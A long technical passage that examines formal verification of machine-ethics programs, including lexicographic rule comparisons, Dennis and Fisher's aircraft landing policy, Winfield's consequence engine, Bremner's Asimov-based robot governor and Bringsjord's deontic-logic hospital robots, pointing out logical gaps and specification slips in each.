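The printed code has six properties, so an action can have any of 2⁶ = 64 patterns of violations. That gives 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs of patterns and 64³ = 262,144 ordered triples. A short program could run the comparison on all of them almost instantly and check that:

- swapping the two actions never changes which one wins;
- an action that violates a hard property never beats one that violates none;
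- the verdict always matches an independently written lexicographic comparison;
- the ranking is transitive.

The last check needs the triples, and the others need only the pairs. If the code passes the third check on every pair, transitivity follows from the proof above, so the triples are a second check of transitivity. A careful tester would also rearrange the table of properties. Six properties have 720 possible orders, so testing every pair in every order takes 2,949,120 comparisons. Each pair should get the same verdict in all 720 orders.

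Running every case proves the result only if the comparison depends on nothing except the six violations. If the code also used a variable left over from an earlier call, the 64 patterns would not cover everything it could do. A tool that analyses the code itself can catch this. *CBMC* (2023) describes a model checker for C that turns a program and its assertions into a logical formula whose solutions are runs that break an assertion. Such tools work within bounds. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) lists limits on loop iterations, recursion depth and data structure size, among others. These bounds can hide errors in a large program, but a loop over six properties ends after six steps, so here the tool could cover every run.

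A model checker checks only the assertions it is given. *CBMC* includes an example function that computes absolute values. The first run checked nothing because the code contained no assertions, so the user had to turn on the check for arithmetic overflow.

Deductive verification is another option. In *Static and Dynamic Verification of Relational Properties on Self-Composed C Code*, Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018) describe a tool they built to prove properties that relate several calls of the same function, such as transitivity. They tried it on 34 comparison functions, 20 flawed and 14 corrected, based on programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. The tool proved transitivity and two related properties for all 14 corrected functions, although they had to restructure one first. It could not prove transitivity for 11 of the flawed functions, and a companion tool found counterexamples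 for almost every unproved property. Programmers evidently do write comparisons that are not transitive, and existing tools can find them.

Enumeration becomes impractical as rules are added. When Censi and colleagues wrote, the code in their company's cars had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Even if every rule had a yes-or-no answer, the possible combinations of answers to 15 rules would form about a billion pairs and 35 trillion triples. A computer can still check every pair, so it makes sense to test the code against the lexicographic definition that way and rely on the proof for transitivity, which involves triples. With 200 rules, there would be too many pairs to check, so both would need a proof.

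### A second hard rule

All these checks can succeed and still miss a difference between the code and what its designers meant. The printed code has one hard property. Drechsler and Plump suggest others for a secure version, such as a rule that only authenticated teachers may change the priorities. Suppose someone adds this rule, and the program has to compare the following two actions:

| | Original hard rule | New hard rule | Truthfulness |
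|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | Violates | Violates | Respects |
| Action B | Violates | Respects | Violates |

Each action violates a hard rule, so the first step of the comparison ranks neither above the other, and the code then compares them by the ordinary priorities. Action A wins because it involves no lie, although it violates two hard rules and action B violates only one. If the ordinary levels also count hard violations, giving the new rule a priority above 50 would prevent this, but a priority below 50 would not.

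Drechsler and Plump call hard rules non-defeasible, and their wording can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, an action that violates a hard rule never beats an action that violates none, and the code satisfies this. On the strict reading, no ordinary property may ever outweigh a hard rule. The code fails this in the example, where truthfulness outweighs the rule about authentication. The strict reading is closer to what most people would expect "hard" to mean.

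Testing the six printed properties could not expose the problem. With a single hard rule, two actions that both violate it are equal in that respect, so it is correct to go on to the ordinary priorities. Checking transitivity would not expose the problem either, because the program still compares lists in dictionary order after the new rule is added. The specification would need a separate requirement that an action that violates more hard rules never ranks above one that violates fewer.

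The program is easy to repair once someone has chosen a reading. It could count hard violations instead of only checking whether there are any, or it could reject both actions and ask a person. Censi and colleagues would object to the second option for a car, which must still choose the least bad outcome when every possible outcome is terrible.

The properties also differ between the code and the text. One of Drechsler and Plump's examples relies on a property against manipulation, which appears in their illustrative table of eight properties but not among the six in the printed code. If two actions differ only in that one manipulates the user, the printed program would report a tie. The printed code omits some helper functions, so the complete program may define this property and may also treat hard rules differently. Anyone who wants to verify the program needs the complete version.

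### Independent rules and reported ties

Drechsler and Plump defend their design on the grounds that people can read it. An earlier paper, *Code is Ethics* (Drechsler and Lüth, 2019), argued that programs only carry out ethical decisions that their developers made, often without noticing. A formal specification makes those decisions visible. For example, a bank can require that its credit-scoring function give the same result for any two postal codes, and anyone can read this requirement without seeing the bank's secret formula. A table of properties and priorities has the same advantage.

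The design is also modular, in that designers write each property separately and don't have to list its exceptions. But adding a property can change existing verdicts. Suppose the specification covers only life and privacy, and a caller asks whether a neighbour is in hospital. If the assistant can only confirm it or falsely deny it, it chooses the denial, which protects the neighbour's privacy. If designers then add truthfulness at priority 50, the assistant reveals that the neighbour is a patient, although nobody changed the privacy rule. Censi and colleagues found that, in general, a new rule is sure to preserve the existing order only if it goes below every other rule. Designers who add one anywhere else should rerun the old cases to see which verdicts changed.

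The program's best feature is that, unlike the first-match engine, it reports a tie when its properties do not determine which action ranks higher. In Drechsler and Plump's plan, such cases become questions for the teacher or harder exercises for the model. This only works if the rest of the system takes the report into account. If a robot carries out the first action on the list whenever there is a tie, the choice is arbitrary again.

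A tie can also hide a real difference, because two actions that violate different properties of the same priority can have equal counts. Drechsler and Plump suggest that later versions might leave some priorities unranked, which would add another kind of undecided case. Rulebooks already permit this, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still defines them this way. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car has three ways past an obstacle. The first stays in its lane but passes too close, while the other two cross the line, one by a shorter path. If keeping the lane and keeping a distance are not ranked against each other, the first option is unranked against both of the others, but the shorter crossing still beats the longer one. A program that recorded "unranked" as "equal" would make the first option equal to both crossings, which is impossible because one crossing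 is better than the other.

### What the yes-or-no predicates leave out

The lexicographic order gives life absolute priority over truthfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains that under such a preference, no amount of the lower good can make up for a loss of the higher one. Many people would accept this where life is concerned. The yes-or-no predicates cause a more serious problem, because they don't record how many people an action endangers. Suppose only two actions are available. One endangers fifty people and involves no lie, and the other endangers one person and requires a lie. Each violates the life property once, so the program compares them on truthfulness and chooses to endanger the fifty.

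Rulebooks avoid this by measuring how serious a violation is. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash at least slows down. But if the top rule is a precise measurement, two actions will almost never score exactly the same on it, and a trivial difference in risk will override everything below. The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, and Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds as a possible extension. Suppose the program ignores a difference of one point in risk and then prefers the action with fewer lies:

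| | Risk to life | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

B beats A because their risks are close enough to treat as equal and B involves fewer lies. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because its risk is two points lower, which is enough to count. The ranking is now circular, so anyone who adds thresholds has to prove transitivity again or give it up.

Many ethical requirements also concern the order of events, such as getting permission before a dangerous action. To express these, Drechsler and Plump borrow from Property Specification Language (PSL), a standard language for stating how hardware should behave over time. The program would compare whole sequences of events by which requirements they violate. A sequence in which the machine discloses a little private information and gets help in time would rank above one in which it keeps the information private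 and lets someone die.

Their sample formula for emergencies also shows how easily a specification can differ from its description. According to the text, the system must respond within a limited window after it detects a threat to life. But the formula uses the operator `next_a` over the next one to two steps, which in standard PSL requires assistance at both steps, while `next_e` would require it at least at one of them. A robot that saved someone at the first step and then stopped would violate the formula as written. Drechsler and Plump present the formula only as an illustration and note that the exact encoding depends on the version of PSL.

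Drechsler and Plump's guarantees also hold only relative to the specification and the world model. Drechsler and Lüth's example of a car illustrates this limit. They specify that the car must never move into a space where its sensors have detected an obstacle, but point out that this keeps the car safe only if obstacles stay still between the measurement and the movement.

In the household example, the program's choice depends on the 1 in the first row of the table. If the assistant does not know that the man is violent, its world model records that telling him the address endangers nobody. Telling him would then violate only privacy, at priority 40, while lying would violate truthfulness, at priority 50. The program compares the two priorities correctly and gives him the address.

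## Checking a hand-built reasoner afterwards: the unmanned aircraft and the robot governor

Drechsler and Plump's program is small enough to check by running every case. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) did something similar in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* for a program that chooses plans for an unmanned aircraft. They gave the program a ranked list of ethical principles and a hand-written procedure for applying them, then used a model checker to show that it picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

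The program is a BDI agent, organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Other software turns sensor readings into beliefs and carries out the actions the agent selects.

In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis explains the checking method with a simpler agent that has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The sensors can give this agent only four combinations of beliefs. The model checker runs it on all four and confirms that it tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The check doesn't require a model of the road or the sensors, but it also doesn't show that the agent will notice a real obstacle.

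The tool, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's own program. At each point where an input could differ, it follows one possibility to the end, then goes back and tries the next. Developers therefore don't need to write a separate model, which might differ from the code.

### Four places to land

The aircraft's policy has four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage the aircraft itself (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). The policy ranks them f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where Dennis and Fisher use ">" to mean that the principle on the left is less serious to violate. Harming people is therefore the worst violation, and damaging property is the least serious.

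Dennis states the rule for comparing plans in three clauses:

1. A plan that violates a principle is worse than a plan that violates none.
2. If both plans violate something, the program ignores the violations they share. The plan with the more serious remaining violation is worse.
3. If the worst remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

In the test scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and may have up to four sites to choose from.

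| Site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | f₄, because landing may damage infrastructure |
| Field with overhead power lines | f₄, because landing may damage infrastructure and objects on the ground |
| Field with people in it | f₁ |

The model checker tried every combination of available sites to check that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available, with similar conditions for the other sites. Fifteen combinations contain at least one site. Under the policy, the aircraft lands in the empty field in the eight that include it, on the road or in the power-line field in six others, and in the field with people only when there is nowhere else to land.

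This check tests the policy as well as the code. Suppose a programmer had read the ranking backwards and made property damage the worst violation. The aircraft would still prefer the empty field to the road, because landing in the field violates nothing. But if it could land only on the road or among the people, it would land among the people. A check that the aircraft always follows its policy would miss this error, because the aircraft would be following the reversed ranking. The scenario check would catch it by comparing the aircraft's choice with what someone had written down in advance that it should do.

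The scenario check is only as good as those expectations. The policy treats the road and the power-line field as equally bad because each violates f₄ once. Dennis and Fisher mention that the objects under the power lines might include other aircraft, and many people would consider damage to those worse than damage to a road. The check cannot detect that the policy ignores this difference unless someone states which site is preferable.

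The team also checked the program using anonymous plans instead of fixed sites. They gave the plans every combination of violated principles and confirmed that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan. In a third version, they varied whether each plan succeeded when the aircraft tried it.

The four principles all differ in seriousness, so the third clause never applies to them. Dennis and Fisher's definition of a policy does allow ties, and then the clause can cause trouble. Suppose a policy has three equally serious principles, S₁ to S₃, and three equally minor ones, M₁ to M₃:

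| Plan | Serious violations | Minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| A | S₁, S₂ | None |
| B | S₃ | M₁, M₂ |
| C | S₁ | M₁, M₂, M₃ |

If the third clause counts all violations, A beats B with two violations to three, and B beats C with three to four. But A and C share S₁, and A's other violation is serious while C's other three are minor, so C beats A and the ranking is circular. Dennis's wording is a summary on a slide, and the program may use a more precise count. Counting violations level by level, as Drechsler and Plump do, avoids the problem.

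### Winfield's consequence engine

The aircraft existed only as a program, but the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues had meanwhile built small robots with a consequence engine. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the outcome for everyone involved, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If a human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows any safe action. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human, so the robot will bump into someone to stop them falling into a hole.

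The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks standing in for the humans. When one human headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in less than a week so that they could model check it. A real arena has infinitely many positions, so they replaced it with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

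They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach. They did prove, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, the human does not fall in.

Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected this to hold for both humans, since the robot might have to choose between them. It held because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both humans then moved at once, the hole blocked the robot's way to the second. Using a second model checker, which calculates probabilities, they found that the first human never falls in and the second does with probability 0.71875. The physical e-puck robots had produced very different results. The calculation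 was exact, but it described a grid on which a robot can cross the arena in one step, so the rough percentages from the e-pucks are better evidence of what a robot would do.

The second human's fate also shows a weakness in the engine, which evaluates one action at a time and so cannot detect when a move that is harmless now will leave the robot unable to help later. Checking individual choices would not reveal this weakness, because the move to the corner was correct under the rules.

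Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. The engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too. It sacrificed the robot only if every alternative either did the same or harmed the human. These results hold for any surroundings if the predicted outcomes are right.

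### A governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a new version built for the Nao, the humanoid robot that the Andersons also used. This version is an ethical governor, a separate component that judges the tasks a robot proposes before the robot carries them out. Winfield's robots had chosen the action with the highest weighted score. Such scores are hard for people to interpret, and they can take so many values that a model checker has too many cases to search. The new governor compares tasks by explicit rules instead.

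The governor simulates each proposed task. If all of them would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, which are points where the robot could step into the human's path. The governor then compares the tasks in pairs using Asimov's laws. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and they don't recommend them as a real code of ethics. One task beats another if it does better at the first point where they differ:

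1. keeping the human away from danger;
2. getting the robot to where a human has ordered it to go;
3. keeping the robot away from danger;
4. a tie-breaker, which is the shorter walk if the human is close to danger and the longer wait at the meeting point if not.

At the first three points, the governor ignores differences between tasks that are both good enough. In most of the experiments, a distance of 1.5 metres from danger was enough, so tasks that leave the human 1.6 and 3 metres away count as equal. Ignoring small differences made the ranking circular in the earlier example with risks and lies. A fixed cut-off doesn't, because it has the same effect as lowering every distance above 1.5 metres to exactly 1.5 and then comparing the numbers, which can't rank in a circle.

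Choosing the cut-off is still an ethical decision. When the team switched on the tie-breakers, they lowered the cut-off to 1 metre to suit the size of the arena. The robot then stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object.

In the experiments, one Nao robot played the human and another ran the governor. When the human walked towards the dangerous object, the robot went to intercept the human, although this put the robot in danger. When the human stood still and ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, the robot obeyed, as Asimov's second law requires. A proof that the governor follows these laws therefore also proves that the robot will walk into danger when ordered to.

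### Every ranking of two or three tasks

For the verification, Bremner and colleagues replaced the simulator with an environment that supplied every possible result of comparing two tasks. Under each law, the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is, so three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations for two tasks. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations before any tie-breakers.

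The team checked one property for each law:

- First law: the governor chooses a task that puts the human in significant danger only if the alternative is worse for the human.
- Second law: it chooses a task that leaves the robot further from where it was ordered to go only if the alternative puts the human in more danger.
- Third law: it chooses a task that is more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative is worse under the first or second law.

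All three held. The computer was an ordinary desktop, an iMac with four cores and 8 GB of memory.

| | States | First law | Second law | Third law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 1,192 | 43 s | 48 s | 52 s |
| Three tasks, with added assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 h 10 min | 72 h 33 min | 76 h 19 min |

Adding one task increased the search time from less than a minute to about three days. Without the added assumptions, the search for three tasks was still running after a week, when the team stopped it.

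They also needed the assumptions to prove that the governor always chooses some task. Without them, the model checker quickly found a counterexample in which the environment returns circular rankings. The governor then chooses nothing, because it selects only a task that beats all the others. The team therefore restricted the model checker to transitive rankings, which rules out 8 of the 27 possible results for three tasks under one law. With the assumptions in place, they proved that the governor always makes a choice.

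Bremner and colleagues defend the assumptions with informal proofs in a supplement. Comparisons of distance and time are transitive, so rankings based on them are too. The proofs also require that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time, which they admit is a limitation. If two tasks tied on everything and beat all the rest, neither would beat the other and the robot would have no task. They suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect when an assumption fails and the proof no longer applies.

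They consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the governor compared five: the two objects in the arena and the three meeting points. Five tasks form ten pairs and give 27¹⁰ combinations, about 206 trillion. That is far too many to search, but a short argument can cover them. The governor chooses a task only if it beats each of the others in a direct comparison, so the properties proved for two tasks apply to every pair in a larger set. And any finite set of tasks with a transitive ranking and no ties has a best one.

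Developers need to check the formulas as carefully as the code. As printed in the article, the first-law formula forbids the governor from choosing a task that is safer for the human than the alternative, which is the opposite of the explanation beside it. The three formulas also refer to the chosen task as `current_plan`, while the program records it as `current_task`. These are probably slips in preparing the article. But if the model checker had received formulas that used `current_plan`, which never exists in the program, it would have reported all three as true whatever the governor did, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Developers can guard against this by also checking that the condition is met in at least one run.

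The proof also depends on a correct translation, because the robot runs Python but the model checker works on a Java version that a tool generates. The tool accepts only a restricted style of Python, in which the actions that a rule triggers contain no loops or branches. Anyone who writes rules in this style can recheck them without building a model by hand, but a bug in the translation could make the Java version behave differently from the robot. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works on Python directly.

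Dennis and Fisher say explicitly that the team verified the governor against Asimov's laws but did not validate the laws themselves.

### Proving the property instead of searching

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet and Simon criticise model checking for the jump from 1,192 states to 1.7 million, and use deductive proof instead. Their method distinguishes moral rules, which say what is good or bad in a given context, from ethical rules, which say which moral rule takes priority when they conflict. For example, one moral rule might limit a car to 30 km/h on ice and another might require at least 80 km/h on a motorway. An ethical rule could put caution first in general, but reverse the order when the car is on the way to an emergency operation.

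An agent cannot obey two conflicting rules at once, so there is no point in trying to prove that it obeys both. Mermet and Simon instead combine the rules and their ranking into a single property that the agent can satisfy:

- When the higher rule applies, the agent obeys it.
- When the higher rule does not apply, the agent obeys the lower one.
- When both apply and some option satisfies both, the agent chooses such an option.

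Their example is an agent that controls the traffic light on a main road. The higher rule prevents accidents by requiring the main road's light to be amber or red whenever the side road's light is green or amber. The lower rule gives the main road priority by requiring its light to be green at all times. No colour satisfies both, so the third condition has no effect. The main light is therefore amber or red whenever the side light is green or amber, and green whenever the side light is red.

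This derived property must hold at every moment, so the main light must be green whenever the side light is red. That forbids a common safety measure, since many junctions keep both lights red for a few seconds to let the crossing clear. A reasonable pair of rules can therefore lead to a poor specification. A theorem prover could confirm that an agent satisfies the property, even though satisfying it would make drivers less safe.

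Mermet and Simon's method describes an agent as a tree of goals and subgoals and generates many small statements for a theorem prover to prove separately. The statements are in first-order logic, so when a proof fails, the developer may not know whether the agent is at fault or the prover was too weak to find the proof. When a model checker finds a fault, it gives a counterexample, which is much more useful to someone who has to fix the program.

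Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, add that the consequence engine applies ethics only when the robot selects an action. A speed limit on ice, by contrast, constrains the car all the time. They want their method to work both on agents designed to be ethical and on agents whose developers never thought about ethics. Like the aircraft and governor teams, they take the ranking of the rules as given.

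Researchers have also applied theorem provers to systems that contain no ethical rules. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (2025), Priya and Rao examined COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and a system that predicts whether to approve loans. They wrote requirements for fairness and explainability in a deontic logic with operators for time, and used an automated theorem prover to test whether the systems met them. Both systems failed some of the requirements on fairness and non-discrimination. Such results depend on the facts about the system's behaviour that the researchers give the prover, and on how they define fairness, because a system can fail one definition and meet another.

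Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check the rules themselves before anyone relies on them. Their rules are fuzzy, so a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conclusions feed into which other rules, and trace everything that can follow from the inputs. This reveals four kinds of fault: rules that can never contribute because another rule is missing, rules that contradict each other, rules that depend on each other in a circle, and rules that duplicate others.

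Some contradictions involve more than two rules. Suppose one rule derives P₃ from P₁ and P₂, and another derives P₅ from P₃ and P₄. A third rule that derives "not P₅" from P₁, P₂ and P₄ then conflicts with the first two together, although it conflicts with neither alone. Dyoub and Lisi recommend removing inconsistent rules, but in an ethical rule base this is risky if it means deleting whichever rule is easiest to delete. Removing the allergy rule, for example, would have ended the contradiction over Mrs Hale's ibuprofen.

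### From the program to the machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof can show how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because the axioms define how that machine works. A real computer has circuits that can overheat or fail, so people can test whether it behaves like the abstract machine but cannot prove that it will.

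Selmer Bringsjord, one of the researchers behind the hospital robots mentioned earlier, replied in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015). He agreed that real-world causation is unreliable but argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself. Fetzer's position rests on an argument, which people can follow and check only with physical brains that make mistakes. If the unreliability of physical things discredits every proof about programs, it discredits Fetzer's argument too.

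The reply answers the claim that program verification is impossible in principle, but it does much less to answer the practical version of the objection. Someone who accepts every step of the proof about the governor can still worry that a motor will jam, because the proof doesn't cover motors. Bremner and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They hold that we can show that an agent in an unpredictable world acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

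Their own experiments support this. The simulator's estimates of how long the robots would take to walk were wrong, so in the first rescue the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The rescue still succeeded because the governor chose again about once a second and kept correcting the robot's course. Model checking had verified that each choice followed the laws, but only the trial showed that the robot would arrive in time.

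*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 workshop of specialists in this field, including Dennis and Fisher. It concludes that assuring autonomous systems is still an unsolved problem. Systems that reason with explicit symbols are often easier to verify, while those that learn from data usually handle large problems better.

One of their case studies is a robotic arm that grasps space debris so that a service vehicle can remove it. The developers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force. They verified the system with a proof tool before running it and with monitors while it ran. The monitors detected faults that the team had introduced on purpose. The physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

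## Hospital robots that may act only on a proof of permission

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a robot that keeps producing proofs while it works, whereas the teams that checked the aircraft and the governor did their proofs before the robot started work. The robot performs an action only if it has a proof that the action is permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The proposal builds on work that Arkoudas and Bringsjord published in 2005.

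The builders start with an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favour any particular theory, and they would let a hospital mix theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. The builders translate the code into logic and add general truths about time and action, along with local facts such as the floor plan. The robot must then take only permissible actions, and it must perform every relevant obligatory action except where obligations tie or conflict.

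If the prover cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses while human overseers work out the answer with an interactive proof system. The team therefore wanted proofs in natural deduction, where a person makes a supposition and derives its consequences. They thought almost no one could read proofs by resolution, the method MedEthEx uses.

Their main argument is that a proof gives stronger grounds for trust than a run of successful trials. But some of the premises, such as which tube leads to which patient, come from observation, which can mislead just as trials can. The team cautiously state their aim as making certifiably ethical behaviour as probable as possible.

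### Two robots in intensive care

Their example is set in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a woman on life support, who should come off it gradually as she recovers. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. Each robot could do one harmful thing. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, so that the woman's organs could go to five people who will otherwise die (the action `term`). R2 could hold back the painkiller to save the hospital money (`delay`). The team rank the four possible outcomes:

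| | R2 delays the drug | R2 gives it on time |
|---|---|---|
| R1 ends life support | Worst | Very bad |
| R1 continues life support | Bad | Best |

The team ask whether a prover can derive the best outcome from each of four candidate codes, named J, J\*, O and O\*. (Code O is unrelated to the obligation operator O.)

| Code | What it requires | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
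| J\* | The same, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O\* | The same, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

An answer of "no" means only that there is no proof. Code O contains nothing about life support, so R1 might leave the machine on, and the best outcome would then occur by luck. O\* is the only code that guarantees the best outcome, so Bringsjord and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is obtainable only under O\*. Under J\*, a prover can derive the worst outcome. A hospital would want to know whether a code has a gap or requires a robot to kill someone, so it should ask about the other three outcomes too.

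### From "ought" to "does"

The example uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, for which Yuko Murakami later gave axioms. Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not which agent ought to bring it about. Horty's logic has an operator for "agent R1 ought to see to it that P", written here as Ought(R1, P), and another for "R1 sees to it that P", written as Ensures(R1, P). With O\* in force, the proof goes as follows.

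1. O\* is in force. (Supposition)
2. O is in force, because O\* includes O.
3. Ought(R2, not delay), from line 2 and the content of O.
4. Ought(R1, not term), from line 1 and the rest of O\*.
5. Ensures(R2, not delay), from line 3 and the assumption that the robots meet their obligations.
6. Ensures(R1, not term), from line 4 and the same assumption.
7. The best outcome, from lines 5 and 6 and the ranking of outcomes.

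The proof depends mostly on lines 5 and 6. The assumption, as the team states it, covers only what they call stringent obligations: if Ought(R, Ought(R, P)), then Ensures(R, P). This seems too narrow for the proof, since lines 3 and 4 each contain only one "ought".

The difference disappears in Horty's logic because of its semantics, which Lyon and van Berkel (2024) describe in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*. A moment of choice is a set of possible worlds. Each agent's options divide the worlds into groups, some of which are marked as best for that agent. An agent ought to see to it that P if P is true throughout the agent's best groups. The marking is the same whichever world is actual, so an obligation that holds in one world holds in all of them, including the best ones. Every obligation is therefore stringent, and the assumption amounts to saying that the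 robots do everything they ought to do.

The logic does not prove this assumption. One of Lyon and van Berkel's examples is a countermodel, in which a cyclist called Jade ought to ride on the left and is able to, but rides on the right.

Bringsjord and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that it has the same form as a theorem of S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity. The theorem says that if P is possibly necessary, then P is necessary. It is equivalent to S5's characteristic axiom, which says that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. (To derive the theorem, substitute "not P" for P in the axiom and take the contrapositive.) But a principle about necessity cannot show that anyone does their duty, and Jade's case shows that the corresponding principle about duty fails.

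The assumption is reasonable as an engineering requirement, because the builders can program the robots to do whatever the prover finds obligatory. They would then need to verify that program, as the governor's developers verified theirs. Without that check, the proof shows only that the robots will not perform two harmful actions if they obey a code that forbids both.

### A formula and its translation

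A formula can also differ from the English it is meant to express, as a slip in the preprint shows. The formula for J\* assigns the duty to delay the painkiller to R2, but the English version beside it assigns the duty to R1. R2 is clearly the intended robot, because it looks after the patient in pain. A prover would not detect the mismatch, since it works only on the formula.

The four queries also wouldn't reveal the error if it were in the formula instead. J\* would still fail to guarantee the best outcome, so all four answers would stay the same. A fifth query, whether J\* leads to the worst outcome, would expose the error. The answer is yes if R2 has the duty and no if R1 has it, because the rule for the worst outcome applies only if R2 delays the drug.

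The four queries would also reveal another error, in the formula for O\*, which joins two if-then statements with "and" but omits the brackets around them. Under the usual conventions, "and" binds more tightly than "if-then", so O\* no longer includes O. A prover that parsed the formula this way could not get past line 1, and the fourth answer would change from yes to no.

### The same example in the Hyper prover

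Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, gave the example to Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover. They rewrote the codes in standard deontic logic and translated them into a description logic, a type of logic for describing categories and relations. Hyper has a decision procedure for this logic, so its search always ends.

They tested O\* by looking for a contradiction. They added to the rules the assumptions that O\* is in force and that something other than the best outcome is permitted, then used Hyper to check whether all of these could be true together. Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show that they could not, and Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.548 seconds.

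Furbach and colleagues describe the query as a test of whether the best outcome will happen, but it shows that the outcome ought to happen. This means that it happens in every ideal situation, where everyone does what they should. They did not assume that robots meet their obligations, so their premises are consistent with a faulty R1 ending life support anyway. Omitting this assumption is arguably an improvement on the original, because it separates what the code requires from whether the robots comply.

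The change of logic also weakens R1's obligation. Horty's logic requires R1 to ensure that life support continues whatever R2 does, while the Hyper version only requires R1 not to switch it off. If R2 gave the painkiller on time and then switched off the woman's life support, the result would still count as the best outcome in the Hyper version.

The team also had to state the ranking of outcomes twice, once for the actual ward and once for every ideal situation. If they had stated it only for the actual ward, Hyper would have found no contradiction, because the rules would not have connected good behaviour in an ideal situation with a good outcome there.

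### When a surgeon fails in his duty

In both versions of the example, the robots behave well. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their two conditions do not cover situations that are already immoral, and that people who work with robots will sometimes fail in their duties. They illustrate the difficulty with a medical version of Chisholm's paradox, in which *s* stands for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

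1. O(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(if s, then t). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If not s, then O(not t). If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Not s. He doesn't operate.

All four could easily be true of a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

5. If O(s), then O(t), from line 2, because the logic distributes "ought" over "if-then".
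6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(not t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. Not O(not t), from line 6, because nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, which is especially dangerous for a robot that needs a proof of permission before it acts. Once someone records that Jones did not operate, the robot can prove that any action is permissible, so the safeguard fails just when a person has done something wrong. The robot could first check its premises for consistency and stop if it found a contradiction, but then one surgeon's lapse could halt it.

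Rewriting the conditionals avoids the contradiction but has a drawback. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compared three versions of a similar case, in which a man ought not to steal but does. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he doesn't, he ought not to be.

- The version with the same structure as the surgery example is inconsistent, as Hyper confirmed.
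- Another version puts both conditionals inside the obligation, as in "it ought to be that if he steals, he is punished". This is consistent, but that sentence now adds nothing. Since he ought not to steal, the logic already implies that it ought to be that if he steals, he is punished, and equally that if he steals, he gets a medal. From the other conditional it follows that he ought not to be punished, although he is a thief.
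- The version that Furbach and colleagues prefer puts both conditionals outside, as in "if he steals, then he ought to be punished". This is also consistent, and it gives the expected verdict that the thief ought to be punished.
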